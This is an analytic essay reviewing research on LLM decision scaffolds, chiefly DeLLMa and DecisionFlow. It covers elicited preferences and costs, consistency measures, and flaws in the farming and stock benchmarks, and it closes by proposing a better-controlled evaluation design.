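DeLLMa obtains utilities by having a model compare outcomes, assuming the comparisons reveal something stable enough to guide a decision. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences measured this way affect how a model behaves in other settings. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average, and no model scored below 88.9% in any of the four subject areas.

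The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the incentive.

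Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could improve their writing, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and the appeal had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also responded to some consequences. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor.

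The utilities still predicted further choices of the same kind very well. A user probably wouldn't want translation quality to depend on whether the model likes the prize, and a scaffold needs utilities to choose between options, not to motivate the model. But utilities are often validated by how accurately they predict held-out comparisons, and the experiment shows that this accuracy doesn't establish that the same preferences govern the model's behaviour in another setting.

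Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied preferences in a setting closer to a scaffold's. They reused the four medical tasks from their work on reported beliefs, and inferred from each model's probabilities and choices how bad it seemed to consider a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral relative to one another. For example, a model that switches from ruling out a disease to diagnosing it at a reported probability of 20% acts as if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

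The table shows how often each model's choice matched the one implied by its reported or supplied probability and a given set of costs. The first column uses the costs the model reported it would apply. The other columns use costs fitted to its choices under each prompt.

| Model | Costs it stated | Fitted costs, plain prompt | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, cost instructions in the prompt |
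|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the model's decisions. Some of the high figures are also easy to achieve, since the models almost always deferred in certain tasks, and a very low cost of deferral reproduces that behaviour. Even so, the stated costs predicted the models' decisions poorly. A scaffold that calculated from a model's stated costs would often produce a different decision from the model's own, and the table doesn't show which decision would be better for the patient.

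The models also had trouble adopting costs that a user specified. Their inferred costs usually moved towards the requested ones, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, but its cost ratios still moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% with minimal reasoning.

Consistency is a strong argument for explicit calculation. If a doctor says that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a program will apply that ratio exactly. Yamin and colleagues simulated such a program using the models' reported probabilities. The simulated benefit of correcting the costs assigned to each error correlated at 0.56 with the benefit of putting those costs in the prompt. When they instead used the costs inferred from the model's new choices, the correlation rose to 0.91. Some increase is expected, because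 the second simulation uses the same choices it is meant to explain. But the increase fits their view that the models' main difficulty was adopting the requested costs. The correlations don't show whether the program or the prompted model made less costly mistakes.

When models were given better probabilities, they became more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had risen, although nobody had changed the penalties. In systems such as the Belief-State Engine, which supply a belief and let the model choose, the supplied probability may therefore change how the model weighs the outcomes as well as its probability estimate. A program that takes probabilities and penalties as separate inputs doesn't have this problem.

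The fitted costs were fairly stable when Yamin and colleagues changed how they obtained the probabilities. Averaging five reports changed the estimated cost ratios by less than 2%, and mentioning the costs when asking for a probability made little difference to the results. However, stable averages over many patients don't guarantee consistent choices for a patient near the decision threshold.

### Measuring consistency without an answer key

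Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a way to grade how closely choices follow expected utility without knowing which ones are correct. If option i has expected utility ηᵢ by the decision maker's own beliefs and preferences, the method assumes that the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(α × ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α × ηⱼ)

where α is the sensitivity to expected utility. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows, the decision maker picks the best option more and more reliably.

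Helzner illustrated the method by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles to take, some with unclear odds. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o's sensitivity (α) fell as the temperature rose in both tasks. In the gambling task, its median estimate fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. With these estimates, if two gambles differed by 0.02 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o would choose the better one about 90% of the time at temperature 0 and 74% at temperature 1.5.

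The method found no clear pattern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but temperature may still have had an effect. In the insurance task, the method could reliably detect only a fall in α of at least about 36 per unit of temperature, which is larger than GPT-4o's estimated fall of about 25. Both models wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble before choosing, and the temperature applied to both steps. GPT-4o's decline could therefore come from less stable assessments, less reliable choices, or both.

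A high α doesn't mean that the beliefs are correct, because Helzner's method infers beliefs and utilities from the choices along with α. In these tests, it put almost no restriction on a model's beliefs about each item beyond general starting assumptions. A farmer who always overestimates the chance of a good year by 0.2 and then calculates perfectly will follow expected utility exactly, but will choose wrongly whenever the true chance is between about 0.37 and 0.57. A scaffold with a biased forecaster has the same problem, and repeating the calculation will never reveal the bias.

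Variation can be a useful warning. If five separate forecasts lead to different crop choices, the farmer learns that the decision is close or the forecasts are unreliable. A scaffold that reports only the winning option hides this, but it can also report the gap in expected utility and how much the inputs vary.

None of these studies tests whether adding an expected-utility program makes the whole process more consistent. The work on wording and incentives covers only models without a scaffold, the Belief-State Engine leaves the choice to the model, and Yamin and colleagues' program is a simulation. A direct test would repeat and reword the same decisions for a model with and without the program, obtaining new probabilities and utilities each time. The experimenter could then score both sets of choices with Helzner's measure, but would still need the true probabilities or the outcomes to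 tell which choices were better.

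## Do the benchmarks measure good decisions?

Judging choices by their outcomes requires many outcomes, but the most reused tests of scaffolds have very few. DeLLMa's farming and stock sets together contain 240 problems, but all the farming answers come from one year's fruit revenues and all the stock answers from one month's share prices. Chen and colleagues tested DecisionFlow on the same problems, so their results depend on the same year and month.

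### One ranking answers every farming problem

Liu and colleagues made 120 farming problems, one for each set of two or more of the seven fruits. The right answer is always the fruit in the set with the highest price times yield in 2022, so anyone who knows how the seven fruits ranked on that measure can answer all 120.

Someone who guesses will on average get

21/2 + 35/3 + 35/4 + 21/5 + 7/6 + 1/7 ≈ 36.4

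problems right, or 30.4%. The best fruit is on offer in 63 problems, since there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to include or leave out the other six, and one of those leaves it with no competitor. By the same reasoning, the second-best fruit is the right answer in another 31 problems.

| What the person answering knows | Problems right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so guesses | 36.4 on average | 30.4% |
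| The best fruit, but gets every other problem wrong | 63 | 52.5% |
| The best fruit, and guesses when it is missing | 82.3 on average | 68.6% |
| The whole order, but with the top two reversed | 88 | 73.3% |
| The top two in order, but gets every other problem wrong | 94 | 78.3% |

When asked directly, GPT-4 got 33 right, slightly fewer than guessing would get. DeLLMa-Pairs got 84 and Top1 got 80, about what someone would score by knowing the best fruit of 2022 and guessing the rest. The highest score in either paper is DecisionFlow's 92 with GPT-4o, which is below the 94 someone would score by knowing the top two. The scaffolds could have reached their scores by finding only one or two facts about 2022, though the scores don't prove that they found no more than that.

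In the fourth row of the table, reversing the top two fruits reduces the number of correct answers by 32, or 27 percentage points, even if the fruits' revenues differ by only a few dollars an acre. DecisionFlow's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.7%, a gain of 29 problems, when it kept three attributes of each fruit instead of two. One such reversal could account for a change of that size.

The design may also explain why DeLLMa's advantage grows with the number of options, which Liu and colleagues present as one of its strengths. The best fruit appears in 29% of the two-fruit problems and 71% of the five-fruit problems, so a method that favours it will tend to do better as the sets get larger, while guessing does worse. Each wrong fruit also appears more often in larger sets, and favouring two of them could explain 20 of the 21 five-fruit problems that GPT-4 failed when asked directly.

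### Why 120 problems are not 120 trials

An ordinary significance test assumes that the answers are independent. Someone who guessed separately on each of the 120 problems would get about 36 right, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone who ranked the seven fruits at random once, then always picked the highest-ranked fruit on offer, would also average 36, but with a standard deviation of about 25. For a method that works like this, the share of correct answers on the 120 problems varies by chance about as much as it would on five independent problems.

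About one random order in 18 gets at least 84 problems right, whereas separate guesses would almost never do so. DeLLMa-Pairs also got 74 stock problems right, and about one random order in nine would match that. If the two sets are independent, the chance of matching both results is below 1%. Luck with a fixed order is therefore unlikely to explain both, but it is much more likely than it would seem if the 240 problems were treated as separate guesses.

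DeLLMa doesn't seem to follow a fixed ranking of the fruits. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown, DeLLMa-Pairs got 16 of the 21 five-fruit problems right, but only one of the seven six-fruit problems. A fixed ranking could get 16 five-fruit problems right only if it put the best fruit first, because ranking any other fruit above it would give the wrong answer on the ten problems that contain both. A ranking with the best fruit first would also get at least six of the six-fruit problems right.

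This is odd behaviour for an expected-utility method. If apples have a higher expected utility than avocados, adding pears to the list can make pears the best choice, but it can't make avocados better than apples. DeLLMa draws and ranks new futures for each problem, so adding pears can change the scores of apples and avocados. Sampling noise may be part of the reason, or GPT-4 may rank futures differently when there are more fruits to compare.

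Rerunning the same problems doesn't fix the shortage of outcomes. Chen and colleagues ran DecisionFlow three times and report the variation between runs, which for GPT-4 on farming is ±1.9 points. Qwen2.5 7B scored 55.00 ± 0.00 on farming, so its score was the same in every run, but this doesn't show how it would have done with the 2019 or 2023 harvest.

### The stock problems have the same structure

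The paper describes the stock set as 120 problems of varying sizes using seven tickers, and the project page from Liu and colleagues says the options are combinations of seven stocks. Seven stocks have exactly 120 combinations of two or more, and Chen and colleagues confirm that the problems have between two and seven options. The chance levels are therefore almost certainly the same as for farming. The correct answer to every problem follows from a single ranking of the seven stocks by their returns from 1 to 29 December 2023.

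This helps explain some strange results. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got 72 of the stock problems right, while GPT-4 got 33 and Qwen2.5 14B got about 25. Llama is the smallest of the three models, so its higher score is unlikely to reflect greater skill at picking shares. If it favoured the share that happened to do best that December, it would get 63 problems right from that preference alone. A preference for one of the weaker shares would similarly explain why Qwen did worse than chance.

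### Sound decisions that count as errors

Grading against the option that turned out best also favours gambles. Suppose an index fund is certain to gain 1% in a month, and three unrelated shares are each equally likely to gain or lose 15%. The fund has the highest expected return and no risk, but it is the best option only when all three shares fall, which happens one month in eight. An investor who always buys the same volatile share holds the best option, or one tied for best, in half of all months, but earns nothing on average. The stock set includes SPY, a fund that tracks a broad index, so the option a cautious investor would naturally choose will rarely be graded as correct.

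One of the failures Liu and colleagues published looks like a reasonable decision with a bad result. GPT-4 chose lemons over pears because lemons had been earning $9,972 an acre against $8,814 for pears. It added that lemon production was at its lowest in five years and prices had risen by 7%. Pears earned more in 2022. A farmer might have expected the lemon shortage to ease, but the summary in the prompt gives no clear sign that pears would close the 13% gap.

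DeLLMa chose pears, but its explanation isn't much better. GPT-4 gave its top rank to a future in which the program had drawn a falling lemon price and a rising pear price. It then wrote that the lemon price "is expected to decrease", treating one imagined future as a forecast. DeLLMa still gets full marks for accuracy here, and the direct answer gets none.

The farmer in the prompt also wants to maximise profit, but the answer key is based on revenue. When GPT-4 used chain of thought to choose between apples and avocados, it rated an increase in labour costs "very likely", which matters for profit but can't affect the score. A farmer who planted any of these fruits after reading a report from September 2021 would not have had a full crop to sell in 2022, because fruit trees and vines take several years to bear. Pointing this out would be good advice but wouldn't raise a model's score.

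### What normalised utility repairs

Liu and colleagues also report normalised utility, which gives partial credit for a near miss. Their farming graph runs from 70% to 100%, which suggests that even the weakest method usually earned most of the money available. GPT-4's direct answers were wrong in almost three quarters of the problems, but the average mistake was evidently much less costly than that error rate implies.

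Normalised utility still depends on the one outcome that happened, and it can reward the wrong policy even when averaged over many years. In the earlier example, avocados earn 100 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, and apples earn 70 and 60. If the probability of a good year is 0.6, avocados have the higher expected value, 68 against 66. But avocados average a normalised utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20/60 = 0.73, and apples average 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82. Dividing by each year's best result makes a bad year count as much as a good one, although less money is at stake.

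| Measure, averaged over many years | Avocados do better when the probability of a good year is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 |
| Money earned | 0.57 |
| Normalised utility | 0.69 |

Normalised utility also depends on where zero is set. Suppose the best share would have turned $10,000 into $12,000, and the chosen one turned it into $11,000. The normalised utility is 0.92 if utility is the final balance and 0.5 if it is the profit. In expected-utility theory, adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the best choice, so it shouldn't change a good measure of decisions either.

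Averaging the money earned over enough independent years avoids both problems. No formula can tell whether a decision was good or lucky from a single year of results.

### Could the models have known the answers?

Leakage occurs when a model's training data contains the answers to a test. To guard against it in the stock problems, Liu and colleagues ended the price history in November 2023 and set the trade in December. OpenAI had already released the version of GPT-4 they used by then, so the model can't have seen the result.

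They mention no such precaution for farming, where the outcomes date from 2022. OpenAI says the training data ends in April 2023 for that version of GPT-4 and in October 2023 for GPT-4o and o1-preview. Anthropic says it ends in August 2023 for Claude 3. The training data for all of these models could therefore include news and market reports from the 2022 season, though perhaps not the final statistics, which usually come out some months after the year ends.

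Leakage probably doesn't explain DeLLMa's gain with GPT-4. The direct prompt and the scaffold used the same model, and if it had remembered and used the 2022 results, it would not have scored below chance when asked directly. There is also little sign that the scaffold drew out memories that the direct prompt didn't reach. It could have, since DeLLMa asks about the price and yield of each fruit in turn, but GPT-4's forecasts of changes in price and yield were no better than uninformed ones.

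Differences in training data, or in which options a model tends to pick, can more easily distort comparisons between models. GPT-4o got 61 farming problems right with a plain prompt, against GPT-4's 33. Better reasoning could explain the difference, but so could six more months of training data or a tendency to pick a different fruit. In the reruns, Llama 3.1 had by far the best plain-prompt score on stocks, and Meta gives its training cut-off as December 2023, the month of the trade. Its training data may have included the outcomes, but a tendency to pick stocks that happened to do well would explain the score equally well. The published results can't rule out either explanation. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so its training data could include the outcomes for both farming and stocks.

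Reusing the problems on current models would be even worse, because the DeLLMa paper prints the right answer for three of the 21 pairs of fruits, and newer models may well have been trained on it. One could test this by asking a model for the 2022 prices and yields without giving it the report. If it can recite them, its farming score isn't evidence of how well it makes decisions.

### What the baselines were given

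DeLLMa with 64 states per option uses about as many tokens as ten chains of thought, while the baselines used one chain of thought or five direct answers. The extra tokens could therefore explain part of the gap, although DeLLMa-Naive's lead on farming suggests that they don't explain all of it there.

Liu and colleagues reply that in early tests GPT-4 often gave the same answer every time, even at temperatures well above 0.5, so extra votes would probably have changed little. This is a good defence of the five-vote limit for direct answers, but it is less relevant to chains of thought, which can take different routes to an answer.

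DeLLMa-Naive draws 50 samples for each problem, while Pairs and Top1 draw 64 for each option, so Pairs and Top1 might have outperformed Naive because they had more data. When Liu and colleagues cut the sample to eight per option, or 16 to 48 in total, Pairs and Top1 did about as well as Naive. Sharing states between options and ranking in batches therefore seem to use samples more efficiently. The test compares only versions of DeLLMa, so it doesn't show how well a baseline could do with the same number of samples.

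Liu and colleagues also compare DeLLMa's cost with that of o1-preview, which is not a DeLLMa variant. The two cost about the same per decision, and they note that OpenAI's discount for batch processing would halve DeLLMa's cost. But similar costs don't mean similar computation, because a developer can charge more for a newer model.

The prompts matter as much as the budgets. DeLLMa's published forecasting prompt lists 16 unknown factors, and 14 of them are the changes in price and yield for the seven fruits, which determine the answer. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 has to come up with its own factors, and in the published example it listed weather, demand, supply chains, pests, labour and trade. According to the paper, a model also identifies DeLLMa's factors, so GPT-4 may have produced the list of 16 in an earlier step. Even so, the baseline prompt should have included the same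 list.

With the chain-of-thought prompt for farming, the model also has to estimate how likely each factor is to occur "within a month". The stock prompt uses the same words, which make sense for a share bought on 1 December and sold on the 29th. A month is the wrong period for a farmer planning next year's crop, and DeLLMa's own prompt correctly refers to the next agricultural season. The mistake may have had little effect, but it suggests that the researchers spent less effort on the baseline than on the scaffold.

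*PlanU* later used DeLLMa itself as a baseline on multi-step tasks, though it acknowledges that DeLLMa wasn't specifically designed for them. In the study of the Belief-State Engine, the baselines most likely to do well never ran.

### When more than one thing changes

Zhu and colleagues distinguish between comparing models and comparing complete systems. What researchers must hold constant depends on which they are comparing. When they compare models, they should give each one the same prompts, tools and budget, and use the same rules to read its answers. Any difference is a confound unless it is part of what they are testing or they planned to vary it.

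DeLLMa's score fell from 84 farming problems with GPT-4 to 33 with GPT-4o, but this isn't a clean comparison of the models. Chen and colleagues copied the first score from the original paper, so the set-up may have changed along with the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that software can accept, repair or reject the same output depending on its settings, so a formatting problem can look like poor reasoning.

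GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 each worked from their own summary of the fruit report, so a model that did badly with DeLLMa may have had a poorer summary. Self-consistency used five votes in the original study and three in the DecisionFlow experiments. Neither difference is likely to produce a 40-point gap alone, but they could easily affect DecisionFlow's four-point lead over DeLLMa.

### Exact tests and realistic ones

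Artificial problems avoid most of these difficulties. When researchers generate the cases themselves, as Sun and colleagues did, they know the true probabilities, can calculate regret exactly and can produce as many independent cases as they like. No model can have memorised the answers. But the evidence given to the model is a table of invented cases, and a model that does well with such a table may not do well with a market report full of vague and conflicting statements.

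Real events test the skill users care about. Liu and colleagues chose farming and stocks as representative, controlled settings, and say they plan to cover more areas. They also advise users to run extensive field tests before relying on such a system. Covering more areas would help, but covering more dates matters just as much. Usable dates accumulate slowly, since harvests come once a year and only those after a model's training cut-off are safe from leakage.

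A mixed design would keep most of the advantages of both. Researchers would take real, unresolved questions, such as whether a river will flood or a wheat price will rise, and attach their own payoffs. For example, the payoff might be −1 for taking a precaution and −3 for missing an event. The payoffs would be artificial but exact, so nobody could dispute the utilities, while the evidence and outcomes would be real.

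The researchers wouldn't need the true probabilities to compare two methods. If they subtract one method's regret from another's, the best option cancels out:

R(a) − R(b) = L(a, p\*) − L(b, p\*)

where a and b are the two methods' choices and p\* is the true probability. The average difference in their actual losses, over many events, estimates this directly.

### A test that would separate the positions

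Every version in such a test should use the same model, evidence, stated payoffs and token budget. The researchers should let the direct-prompting version use its tokens for longer reasoning or more votes. They should tune all the prompts on a separate set of questions and finalize them before the test begins.

| Version | Probabilities | Payoffs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None requested | In the prompt | Model |
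| Full calculation | Model's | Used exactly | Program |
| Probability only | Model's | Ignored | Program, by likeliest to be best |
| Utility only | Equal for every outcome | Used exactly | Program |
| Calculation without the program | Model's, shown back to it | In the prompt | Model |

If the full calculation beat the direct prompt and the utility-only version did much worse, that would suggest the model's forecasts were improving its decisions, which DeLLMa's tests failed to show. If the full calculation tied with the last version, the benefit would have come from stating probabilities, and the program would be unnecessary. If the direct prompt did as well as everything else, a developer could reasonably skip the scaffold.

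The test needs unequal payoffs to distinguish the second version from the third. If taking the precaution has a payoff of -1 and missing the event has a payoff of -3, the two versions lead to different choices whenever the forecast probability is between 1/3 and 1/2. In that range the event probably won't happen, but the precaution is still worth taking. On the DeLLMa problems graded by accuracy, a method never gets credit for getting such a case right.

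To test the case for planners, a benchmark would also need to let methods pay for information before choosing. A method could, for example, buy a river-level reading or wait a week for a crop forecast, at a stated price. A planner with an accurate description of the problem should do better on such tasks than a program that scores only immediate results or one that always checks first.

The test would need a few hundred unrelated events. Suppose the scaffold is right and the direct prompt wrong on 20% of events, and the reverse happens on 10%. About 230 independent events would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting them would take about 19 years at one event a month, or about a year at 20 a month. Asking about each event at several payoffs would show more about a method's choices, but the answers about one flood all depend on the same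 river, so they should count as one trial.

At the top price that Liu and colleagues give for a DeLLMa decision, 240 decisions would cost only about $90. It would be harder to find events with unrelated outcomes, since a drought or a market crash could decide dozens of questions at once. Researchers could collect all the answers on the first day, so the model wouldn't have to remain available for the whole year, but developers might replace it before the results came in.
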